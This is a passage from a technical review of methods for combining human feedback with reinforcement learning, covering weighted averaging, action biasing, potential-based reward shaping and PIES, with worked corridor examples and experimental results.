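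After 10,000 steps in MetaDrive with real people, PPL reached the destination in 76% of tests using 2,900 human steps, while PVP reached it in 46% using 4,900. PVP's own earlier result of 86% took four times as many steps. In a simulated table-wiping task, with a trained program in place of the person, PPL succeeded 80% of the time after 200 expert steps, compared with 58% for PVP after 2,300.

PPL worked better with both imitation and the preference loss than with either alone. In tests with a simulated expert in MetaDrive, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for the preference loss alone. Copying the human's action into the predicted states without marking the agent's action as worse gave a 36% success rate. When Cai and colleagues replaced the simulator's predictions with a simple model of the car that assumed all other traffic stood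 still, success fell only to 78%. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

PPL doesn't solve the case in which the person has judged only S2. The predicted path follows the action the person rejected, so if the person rejects "left" in S2, the correction reaches S1. S3 and S4, which lie on the path the person prefers, still receive no label.

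## Weighted averaging of human judgements and the agent's estimates

Once training is under way, an agent often holds two numbers for the same move, one from the person or a model of the person and one from its own experience. An obvious compromise is a weighted average:

w × human value + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The agent can average the human's judgement with its own estimate when it chooses an action or when it computes a TD target, and training on the sum of two losses averages them implicitly. Where the averaging happens matters as much as the weight, because a human error that affects only the choice of action does not change the value estimates, while an error in a target spreads to other states.

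### Averaging when the agent chooses an action

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained two networks side by side. A DQN critic Q learned only from the task's rewards, and Deep TAMER's feedback model Ĥ learned only from the human. The two came together only when the agent acted:

action = the a with the highest α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Dividing this sum by α_q + α_h would make it an average without changing which action scores highest. Both weights start at 1. The agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, so the human's weight halves about every 6,900 steps and the choice of action eventually depends only on Q.

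Feedback never enters Q's targets, but a mistaken judgement can still control behaviour for a long time. Suppose reaching S5 pays 1 and Q already holds the correct values, while Ĥ wrongly predicts −1 for moving right from S3 and +1 for moving left. Q is higher for right by 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, and Ĥ is higher for left by 2. Because the two are on different scales, equal weights give Ĥ more influence than Q. The agent moves left until α_h drops below 0.086, which takes about 24,600 steps.

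To test the method, Arakawa and colleagues simulated a human observer with realistic flaws. In Maze, the agent had to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, starting five cells away. The observer gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and −1 for any other move. In Taxi, the agent had to collect and then deliver a passenger, so the right direction changed halfway through. The researchers averaged 30 runs for each condition.

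- **Delayed feedback.** In Maze, 30% of judgements arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. Without delay, a DQN agent that added the feedback to its reward did better than plain DQN. With delay, the two performed about equally.
- **Random feedback.** The observer stayed silent on some steps at random. Fewer judgements made every method worse, and Deep TAMER suffered most because it had nothing else to learn from.
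- **Discontinued feedback.** The observer left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stagnated, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task's rewards and did best in both games.

DQN-TAMER was the most robust method throughout. However, the delay test doesn't isolate the effect of where feedback is used, because the reward-adding agent credited each judgement to the step on which it arrived, while DQN-TAMER spread it over recent steps. DQN-TAMER did well even though it wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

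Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car to get through a physical maze, using a person's facial expressions, captured by a camera, as feedback. A happy expression counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The car learned the maze even though the expression classifier was wrong about 15% of the time. The demonstration did not include a comparison with other methods.

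### Averaging in the target

The agent can instead put the average into the target towards which it moves the value:

y = w × h(s, a) + (1 − w) × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here h(s, a) is the human's estimate of the Q-value.

It is possible to calculate how far a human error can spread. Suppose the human's values are never wrong by more than e, and let E be the largest error in the agent's values once learning has settled. The human part of the target contributes an error of at most we. The TD part inherits the error of the next state, which is at most E and which the agent multiplies by γ and by 1 − w. Therefore

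E ≤ we + (1 − w)γE

and, solving for E,

E ≤ we / (1 − (1 − w)γ)

| Weight w on the human | Largest error, γ = 0.9 | Largest error, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09e | 0.50e |
| 0.05 | 0.34e | 0.84e |
| 0.2 | 0.71e | 0.96e |
| 0.5 | 0.91e | 0.99e |

Even a 5% weight on human judgements can introduce a third of their error into the agent's estimates at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and most of it at γ = 0.99. The agent applies the weight again at every step, so the small contributions add up, and a longer horizon includes more of them.

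Averaging in human judgements with weight w makes the agent learn faster. Each time the agent updates all its values once, its initial error is multiplied by at most γ without the human and at most (1 − w)γ with the human. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.2, these factors are 0.9 and 0.72, so the initial error falls to 1% after about 14 rounds of updates instead of 44. The error that came from the human remains.

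The table assumes that the agent has a human value for every state, as it would with a human-feedback model. If the agent averages only in states the person has judged, and those states are always at least k steps apart, γᵏ replaces γ in the bound. With k = 10, the bound for a weight of 0.2 falls from 0.71e to 0.28e, so sparse feedback does less harm when the judgements are wrong, but it also helps less when they are right.

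Even a person who ranks every pair of moves correctly can mislead the agent. Suppose reaching S5 gives a reward of 1, w is 0.2, and the person overrates every move by 0.8. Moving right from S4 is then worth 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.16, and moving right from S3 is worth 1.175. Moving left from S4 is worth 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.72 × 1.175 = 1.168, slightly more than the 1.16 for moving right and finishing. The agent turns back because w × h acts as a reward that the agent receives on every step until the episode ends.

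### A prior value for the next state

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, mix the two numbers one step later, in the value of the next state:

y = r + γ × [ (1 − λ) × h(s′) + λ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The heuristic h is a prior guess at the best return from each state. λ is the weight on the learner's own estimate, so a smaller λ gives more weight to the heuristic. The task's reward keeps its full weight. The heuristic needs only one number per state, which suits a person who can tell a promising position from a poor one but can't rate every move.

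Multiplying out the formula shows that HuRL is equivalent to adding (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward and lowering the discount factor to λγ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount factor is 0.94, so the agent looks about 17 steps ahead instead of 100 and relies on h to estimate later rewards. At λ = 0 it looks one step ahead, and at λ = 1 it ignores h.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return is the sum of two terms. One, the regret, is the loss from solving the shortened problem imperfectly. The other, the bias, is the loss from solving the shortened problem instead of the original one. Reducing λ makes the shortened problem easier, so the agent can reach low regret with less experience, but a poor guess then causes more bias. If h is within ε of the correct values, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

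(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)² × ε

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the bound on the bias is 7.8ε. The argument used for the target average limits the error in the values themselves to 0.64ε. The bound on the bias is larger because it applies to lost return, and a small error in the values can lead to a wrong choice on every step. It is also loose, since at λ = 1 it still allows a loss of ε although the true bias is zero.

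It also matters whether the guesses are too high or too low. Cheng and colleagues call a set of guesses improvable if each state's guess is no higher than what the agent would get by taking the best single step and then receiving the guess for the next state. With improvable guesses, only underestimates along the best route add to the bound on the bias. In the corridor, guessing zero everywhere is improvable. Guesses that are 0.8 too high are not, because S4 would have a guess of 1.8 while the best step from it yields only 1.53. An overly cautious person is therefore safer than an overly generous one, but trainers tend to give praise readily.

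Adding the same constant to every guess has no effect in a task that never ends, but it misleads the agent in the corridor because S5 ends the episode and has no guess to add the constant to.

The experiments used five simulated robot tasks and no human trainers. For a reaching task with an uninformative reward, the guess came from the distance between the arm and its goal. For the other four, a network learned to predict returns from recordings of partly trained agents. Over 30 runs per task, HuRL generally learned much faster than the same algorithm without a guess. The gain was small for a running robot, and a swimming robot may have settled on a worse solution. A guess of zero with the same kind of schedule for λ didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in h and not only from the shorter horizon. In a hopping task, a nearly constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and performance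 dropped above 0.98. Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for each task and each guess, which would rarely be practical with a live teacher.

### An average hidden in a sum of losses

Some methods average without any explicit w. Suppose training pulls the same Q-value towards a human label of 1 and towards a TD target y, and adds the two squared errors:

(Q − 1)² + (Q − y)²

The sum is smallest where its slope, 2(Q − 1) + 2(Q − y), is zero, at Q = (1 + y)/2. Equal losses therefore give the human a weight of one half. If the losses have coefficients a and b, the value settles at (a + by)/(a + b), so the human's weight is a/(a + b). Including a loss more often in the training batches has the same effect as raising its coefficient, so a designer who samples human steps more often also raises w, perhaps without meaning to.

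Proxy value propagation, which adds these two losses for human actions, therefore doesn't hold a labelled action's value at exactly 1. In the corridor without a task reward, if moving right from S4 is labelled, its TD target is 0 and its value settles at 0.5. Every earlier value is half what it would have been, but moving right is still worth more than moving left in every cell. If the only label is on moving right from S2, that action's value settles at 0.84. Turning back from S3 is worth 0.76 and continuing right is worth 0.61, so the agent still circles between S2 and S3.

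The average depends on the squares. If training added absolute errors instead, every value between y and 1 would fit equally well.

Averaging can also lower a correct estimate, as when a person underrates a move that the agent has found to be excellent. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes a critic that avoids this by learning a reference value from successful human experience and penalising only estimates below it. If the reference is 0.8, the critic penalises an estimate of 0.6 but not one of 0.95, so the agent can outperform the human. If the reference is too high, however, the critic also penalises correct estimates that fall below it.

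### Eight ways to add a human model to task rewards

The best-known comparison of places to use human feedback began with TAMER+RL, which combines an already trained TAMER model with ordinary reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that human feedback is flawed but supplies information that task rewards, though correct, lack. They tested eight ways of combining the two on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock between two hills to reach the top of one, losing 1 point per step.

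The learner was SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent takes next. The human models came from two of 19 people who had trained a TAMER agent earlier, one whose agent performed best and one whose agent was near the middle of the group. For each technique that needed a weight or constant, Knox and Stone tried four to six powers of ten and reported the best. They ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes. The table compares each combination's total reward with that of SARSA(λ) alone.

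| Technique | What the human model Ĥ changes | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Adds weight × Ĥ to the reward | Better |
| 2. Extra feature | Becomes an additional input to the critic | Worse |
| 3. Initial values | Sets Q at the start | Small, inconsistent gain |
| 4. Q augmentation | Adds constant × Ĥ to Q in choices and in updates | Better |
| 5. Extra action | Offers "do what Ĥ prefers" as another action | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
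| 6. Action biasing | Adds weight × Ĥ to Q in choices only | Best |
| 7. Control sharing | Chooses the action outright with probability p | Second best |
| 8. Potential-based shaping | Adds the change in a state's highest Ĥ to the reward | Little effect |

These results are for agents whose Q-values started low, at about −120. Starting at 0 is optimistic in Mountain Car, where every return is negative, and it worked well for SARSA(λ) on its own but not for the combinations. Optimistic values can only fall with experience. When the human model steers the agent towards good actions, the values of those actions fall, and the untried bad actions begin to look better. Knox and Stone found this pattern in the step-by-step records.

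Only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than the better of the two TAMER agents did alone. Action biasing did significantly better than control sharing over the whole run, perhaps because it only influences the agent's choice of action, whereas control sharing overrides it completely.

In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) tested the four successful techniques (1, 4, 6 and 7) on a second task, Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They also varied the weight of each technique over a wide range, because a trainer can't normally run hundreds of trials to find the best one. They examined how badly the worst weight performed, how wide the useful range was, and whether any weight worked in both tasks.

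Action biasing and control sharing did best on these criteria and also at their best weights. In both tasks, they beat SARSA(λ) and the TAMER agent on total reward and final performance. Q augmentation came next and reward shaping last. In Cart Pole, even the best weight for reward shaping made no significant difference. Techniques did better the more they influenced the choice of action and worse the more they altered the value update.

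Knox and Stone explain that reward shaping usually aims to guide exploration but does so indirectly, by distorting the reward. Influencing the agent's choice of action guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from experience. In the corridor, a person who steers the agent to the right gets it from S1 to S5 in four steps. The agent receives the real reward there, and ordinary TD learning propagates its value back to S1.

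The approach requires a task reward. If the corridor gives none, the steered agent learns that every move is worth zero, and when the human's weight fades, it has learned nothing from the feedback. Methods without a task reward must therefore incorporate the human's judgement into the values or the policy.

The human's influence faded after each episode in every technique except Q augmentation, where it stayed constant. Some of the gap between action biasing and Q augmentation may therefore come from fading rather than from where the average is applied. Fading can't explain all the differences in performance, since the human's influence also faded in reward shaping, which did worst.

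### What later comparisons found

Several later results support the same conclusion. Advise and Deep Policy Shaping, which use the feedback to influence the choice of action, mostly did better than methods that added it to the reward or the Q-values. DQN-TAMER's tests also support this conclusion, subject to the reservation about delay.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that the ranking holds in general. They argued that influencing the agent's actions may be better only if the person makes few errors and has enough influence on learning. In their method, the agent learns which of the same four techniques to use. It picks one per episode, favouring those that have earned high returns, then updates the record of all four, giving more credit to techniques that would probably have chosen the same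 actions. Yu and colleagues report that this did well against any single technique in Pac-Man and Cart-Pole, with simulated and real trainers. The method needs many episodes to tell the techniques apart, and even on a 5 × 5 Pac-Man board one run with a real person took about an hour and a half.

Cheng and colleagues' HuRL is a stronger exception because it changes the target and still speeds up learning. The difference probably comes from what the human or prior signal measures. Knox and Stone's models predicted approval, typically between −2 and 2, in a task where a good run scored about −100. Adding approval to that return mixes two units. HuRL's heuristics estimated return, so they were on the same scale as the values they replaced. The case against altering the update is therefore strong for approval scores and weaker for estimates of return.

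*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the insight that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the main theoretical contribution of this line of work. It classifies policy shaping as a method that guides the agent alongside the reward without becoming part of it. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) notes that most deep interactive methods still apply advice only to the current state and discard it after one use. TAMER+RL and DQN-TAMER avoid this waste by using a model of human feedback.

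### Setting the weight

**A fixed weight** is the simplest rule, but using it in the learning target leaves a permanent error in the value estimates, which can be as large as the bound above. If it is used to choose actions instead, the agent will keep making mistakes wherever the human's preference is wrong and outweighs its own.

**A weight that fades with time** eventually removes the error. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode, which halves it in 34 episodes and leaves 13% after 100. But the weight fades in every state at once. If the agent first reaches S4 in episode 200, the human's advice there has less than 2% of its original weight, although the agent has no experience of its own to replace it. Advice that a person gives late in training also has almost no weight.

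**A weight that depends on visits** decreases separately in each state. One version is w = k/(k + n), where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state and k is the number of visits the human's judgement is worth. With k = 5, the weight is 1 in a state the agent has never visited, 0.5 after five visits and 0.1 after 45. But visits are an imperfect measure of knowledge when the agent bootstraps, because it learns little from 45 visits to S2 if its value for S3 is still wrong.

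In large tasks the agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, therefore measured how recently the person had trained the agent in similar states. The agent describes each state by a list of features f, numbers from 0 to 1 that overlap between neighbouring states, and keeps a trace e for each feature. During training, each trace rises by 0.2 times its feature, up to a maximum of 1. At other times all traces decay. The human's weight is

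c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where c is a constant. Suppose each corridor cell has a feature that is 1 in that cell and 0.5 in the cells next to it. After one training step in S3, the trace for S3 is 0.2 and those for S2 and S4 are 0.1. The human's weight is then 0.15c in S3, 0.10c in S2 and 0.03c in S1. A person can join at any time with this rule, and their influence is strongest where they have just been teaching.

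Knox and Stone tested the rule with one of them as the trainer, who began giving feedback either at the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 to 25 episodes. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than SARSA(λ) in both tasks, and even in the least convincing case the reward was almost twice that of SARSA(λ). With only three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

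**A weight based on agreement** is meant to reflect how reliable the person is. *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains* (Sridharan, 2011) keeps the best few policies that the agent has learned from task rewards and measures how often each chooses the same action as a policy learned from the human. The weight is the average of these agreement rates, with better policies counting for more. If one policy clears 100 lines of Tetris and agrees half the time, and another clears 300 and agrees 90% of the time, the weight is (100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.9) / 400 = 0.8.

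In Tetris, with about two pieces of feedback per game, an agent using this rule cleared significantly more lines than one using a weight that faded after each game. In a simulated football task, the rule worked better than learning without feedback, even though the four participants deliberately gave wrong feedback one time in ten. However, it gives a person's advice the most weight when the advice matches what the agent already does, so advice based on something the agent hasn't discovered gets the least.

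**A weight that depends on uncertainty** has a basis in statistics. If the human's value and the agent's own have independent errors with variances σ_h² and σ_q², the most accurate average uses

w = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_h²)

Suppose the human's value for a move is 1 with a variance of 0.04, and the agent's is 0.4 with a variance of 0.16. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives the human a weight of 0.8 and an average of 0.88. Once more experience has reduced the agent's variance to 0.01, the human's weight falls to 0.2. This method needs accurate variances, but a critic that has bootstrapped from its own errors can have a low estimated variance even when its value is wrong.

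Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, used this ratio to set how far feedback moves an action. Their method, PPMP, is for continuous actions such as steering, and the person only indicates "more" or "less". The agent's policy network has ten output heads, and the spread of their outputs serves as σ_q². The size of the correction, as a share of the range of possible actions, is 0.25 + 0.5G, where G is the ratio. The correction therefore grows with the policy's uncertainty, from a quarter of the range to three quarters, and even the smallest correction is large enough for the person to see an effect.

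In practice, G may rarely take intermediate values. Scholten and colleagues set the feedback's variance to 10⁻⁸, so G exceeds 0.99 as soon as the heads' standard deviation passes 0.001. The corrections would become noticeably smaller only if the heads agreed almost perfectly.

PPMP also trains a network to predict corrected actions, and a critic that learns from the task's reward chooses between the prediction and the policy's own action. The human therefore influences which actions the agent tries but not how it computes values. In three simulated control tasks, PPMP learned faster than the same algorithm without feedback and was robust to some wrong feedback. An agent that learned only from corrections failed when more than 10% of them were wrong. In Lunar Lander, feedback from a simulated teacher that could fly but not land still helped, and the agent learned to land from the reward. Further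 tests with three human participants gave similar results.

*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) adds a way to detect when large corrections are no longer useful. The agent takes large steps while a person keeps saying "more", and smaller ones when they alternate between "more" and "less", because the action is then probably near the right value.

Tian, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Dynamic Weighted Experience Replay for Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used uncertainty to weight stored steps instead of values. Their agent hands control to the person when its uncertainty passes a threshold. In the critic's loss, each human step has a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of steps in the replay buffer. The agent's steps share the remaining weight, with smaller shares for steps it was more uncertain about.

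The formula only partly achieves its stated aim of giving human steps priority. Human and agent steps both have an average weight of 1/N, so the agent's steps can't all weigh less than the human ones. For example, with one human step and three agent steps whose uncertainties are 0, 0.5 and 1, the agent's steps get weights of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.14, while the human step gets 0.25, which is less than the agent's most confident step.

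In Lunar Lander, Tian and colleagues' agent landed successfully in 85% of training episodes, compared with 74% for an earlier method with human guidance and 70% for a DQN variant without human guidance. They didn't test the threshold and the weights separately, so the gain may come more from asking for help at the right moments than from the weighting.

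## Reward shaping from human input

Reward shaping adds the human's judgement to the task's reward instead of averaging it with the agent's own estimates. The plain version came last among the four successful techniques in Knox and Stone's tests of TAMER+RL. A restricted version guarantees that the best policy stays the same whatever the person says, which no form of averaging in the target can guarantee.

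### When praise outweighs the task

Suppose reaching S5 gives a reward of 1 and the person adds a bonus c for every step to the right. From S4, finishing earns 1 + c, while moving back and forth between S4 and S3 forever earns 4.74c, which is more when c exceeds 0.27. A bonus just over a quarter of the task's reward is therefore enough to change which policy is best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the best-known case of a shaping reward producing unintended behavior, which Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again.

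### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for each move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this never changes the best policy, whatever the potentials are. They also proved that any other extra reward for transitions, except one that only rescales the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot safely use one.

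The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's return shifts equally. Likewise, every correct Q-value in a state s drops by Φ(s), so the gap between left and right does not change.

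Suppose the person rates how promising each cell in the corridor is, giving S1 to S4 potentials of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. S5 ends the episode and gets a potential of 0.

| Extra reward for moving | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| Left | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.26 |

Going from S2 to S3 and back now earns 0.14 − 0.9 × 0.24 = −0.076. Repeating this loop forever earns −0.076 / 0.19 = −0.4. Walking from S2 to the exit earns 0.14 + 0.108 − 0.648, which is also −0.4. The extra rewards are the same for both plans, so the task's own reward, worth 0.81 from S2, makes walking to the exit the better plan.

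A loop can still earn positive shaping reward. If S2 had a potential of −3, each trip to S3 and back would earn 0.57, and circling forever would earn 3. Leaving for the exit would also earn 3, so the loop has no advantage over the alternatives.

The end state needs care because the sum stops there and its last term doesn't cancel. If the person gave S5 a potential of −2, finishing from S4 would carry an extra penalty of 1.8, which is larger than the task's reward, and the agent would never finish. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every end state to zero.

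Missing ratings do not cause this damage. If the person rates only S3, at 0.6, and the program sets the other potentials to zero, the agent gains 0.54 on entering S3 from S2 and loses 0.6 on leaving it. The two cancel when the loss is discounted to the moment of entry. The best policy is therefore the same with one rating or with none, which suits sparse feedback. The ratings can still change how the agent behaves before it learns that policy.

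### A potential as a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by the potential Φ(s) in every state. Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

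One step in the corridor shows why. The shaped agent's values start at zero, so when it moves right from S2, its TD target is 0.14, which is 0.14 above its estimate. The other agent starts with values of 0.4 in S2 and 0.6 in S3, so its TD target for the same move is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, also 0.14 above its estimate. With α = 0.5, the two agents' values for S2 become 0.07 and 0.47. These still differ by 0.4, the potential of S2, and this difference stays the same after every later update.

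A human potential function is therefore an initial estimate of the values, which experience overwrites. The person's estimate stays unchanged in states the agent never visits. In states it visits often, each update with α = 0.5 halves the starting value's remaining contribution to that entry, although for a while the update targets also include the person's guesses for neighbouring states. This resembles the weight on human input that decreases with visits, but nobody has to set it.

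The equivalence has conditions:

- The agents must choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state, not by their absolute size. Picking the best action qualifies, and so do the two common ways of adding random exploration.
- The values must sit in a table. Wiewiora's argument extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces, but not to neural networks in general.
- The experiences must be identical.

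*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls these conditions unrealistically strict. For small tasks, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values directly instead of shaping. This is hard in large or continuous tasks because a designer can't simply write chosen values into a network, whereas shaping can use any function of the state.

The equivalence also fits Knox and Stone's results in Mountain Car, where initializing the Q-values from the human model and using that model as a potential both made little difference.

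### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

A person who presses "good" is usually judging an action, and a potential on states can't express that. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials on state-action pairs:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. The correct Q-values now drop by Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions in a state, so the ranking of actions can change. The agent must therefore add the potential back whenever it chooses an action, picking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

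Adding the potential back to the Q-values is essential. Suppose the person wants to encourage moving right from S3, and the program sets the potential of that move to 1 and all others to 0. The praised move then earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, so an agent that followed its Q-values alone would learn to avoid it. With the potential added back, the move starts with a score of 1, as if its Q-value had started there.

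People also change their ratings as training goes on. Earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed. Their rule is to use each potential as it stands when the agent is in the state:

F = γΦ(s′ on arrival) − Φ(s on departure)

The same potential is then added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it next leaves, so the terms still cancel. Suppose the person raises S3's potential from 0.6 to 1 while the agent is moving there from S2. The agent receives 0.5 on the way in and −0.64 on the way back, for a discounted total of −0.076, the same as before the change.

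A replay buffer can break this pairing. If the program recomputes the arrival potentials of stored steps but keeps the old departure potentials, the agent gains 0.5 for entering S3 and loses only 0.24 for going back. Including the task reward, circling from S2 is then worth 1.49, compared with 0.77 for finishing. Recomputing both potentials with the current ratings avoids the error, although the critic then trains on a slightly different reward after every revision.

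A similar problem arises when a designer wants the human's influence to shrink over time. The designer must fade the potential itself, which gives a shaping reward of γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight when the agent leaves s and w′ is the weight when it arrives at s′. Multiplying the finished shaping reward by a falling weight instead leaves terms that don't cancel.

### Turning praise into a potential

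Ratings of states are harder to give than praise. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to convert any feedback into a potential automatically. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, their agent learns a second value function Φ from the feedback f with its sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[ −f + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

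β is a learning rate. The agent uses the successive estimates of Φ as changing potentials on state-action pairs. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −f + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, and rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = f

The shaping reward thus reproduces the feedback. If the person gives +1 for every step to the right and the agent always moves right, Φ converges to −1 in S4, −1.9 in S3 and −2.71 in S2. The shaping reward for moving right from S2 is then −1.71 + 2.71 = 1.

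Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner and advice of +1 for every move right or down. An agent that added the advice directly to its reward got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to follow a loop instead of heading for the goal. The agent with the learned potential improved faster than one without advice.

In Cart Pole, the advice favoured pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, and an episode ended successfully after 10,000 steps. With the best discount factor for each method, the agent averaged 9,181 steps per episode over all 100 episodes with the learned potential, 6,821 with the advice added directly as a bonus, and 3,122 with no advice. The bonus did less harm here than on the grid because repeating good pushes keeps the pole up, which is the goal.

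Those tests used programmed advice. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) had people watch an agent play a version of Super Mario, making 25 decisions a second, and press a key when it did something good. People advised the agent for five episodes, and it then played another 95 alone. They pressed the key on about 1.5% of steps, or about 45 times per session. The table gives the average points over 21 runs of each kind.

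| Advice | First five episodes | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| None | −376 | 470 |
| From people who didn't know how the agent represents the game | 401 | 677 |
| From people who did | 402 | 774 |

The two groups of advisers did not differ significantly. The gain from 45 key presses is large, considering that the agent's situation is represented by 7,072 features for each of 12 actions and that the researchers treated the delay from reaction time as noise rather than trying to correct for it.

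The method counts silence as a score of zero, so praise that the person doesn't repeat gradually wears off.

### The flaw and the repair

Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that their method inherited the guarantee. An agent that uses potentials on actions must add them back to its value estimates when it chooses an action, but they argued that only the initial potential matters, so the agent would have nothing to add if Φ starts at zero.

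Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is wrong. The sum of shaping rewards starts when the agent is in the state in question, so the potential left after cancelling is the one at that moment, not the one at the start of training. The agent's Q-values therefore equal the true values minus the current Φ(s, a). Praise makes Φ negative, so the Q-values of praised actions stay too high permanently.

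Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals the praise, so an agent that maximises task reward plus shaping reward is maximising task reward plus praise. In the corridor, with praise of 1, the best policy for that sum is to circle. The agent on the 20 × 20 grid did not learn such a policy, perhaps because its learning rate shrank before the praise could outweigh the task reward. Good advice in both original tests also helped to hide the error.

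Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid, where an adviser rewarded every move away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent never learned the best policy, even when it initially explored on 30% or 50% of its steps. Adding back the current potential restored the guarantee, and the corrected agent found the best route despite the bad advice.

With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Suppose all values are zero, both learning rates are 0.5, the task has not yet given any reward, and the person praises the agent the first time it moves right from S3. Φ for that move falls to −0.5, but the shaping reward is zero because both potentials were zero when the agent moved. The corrected score, Q + Φ, is −0.5, so the praised move scores lower than the untried one. If the values in S4 remain at zero, further praise brings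 the score to −0.5, −0.375 and −0.25, and it never rises above zero. This happens because the correction always uses the newest potential, while the earlier shaping rewards were calculated from older, less negative ones.

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative is policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task's reward only, learns Φ from the feedback as before, and picks the action with the highest

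Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. This is action biasing, the technique that did best in Knox and Stone's comparison, except that −Φ also includes the praise that later actions will bring. TAMER's model predicts only the feedback for the current action.

With good advice, PIES learned faster than plain Sarsa on the 20 × 20 grid and in Cart Pole, while the corrected version of the earlier method did not. PIES still reached the best policy with the bad adviser on the small grid. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. For the small grid, they used C = 50 with the good adviser and C = 5 with the bad one, so the bad adviser's influence ended within about five episodes. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a fixed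 schedule may spend too many steps on bad advice and too few on good advice, and a designer with a new human teacher doesn't know in advance whether the advice will be good.

Because Φ accounts for future steps, PIES can also circle while ξ is high. In the corridor with praise of 1 per step right, a PIES agent whose values have converged prefers pacing back and forth until ξ falls below 0.27, which takes about 73 episodes with C = 100. PIES still beat plain Sarsa on the grid with the same kind of advice and the same C.

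### Where human feedback stands in the theory today

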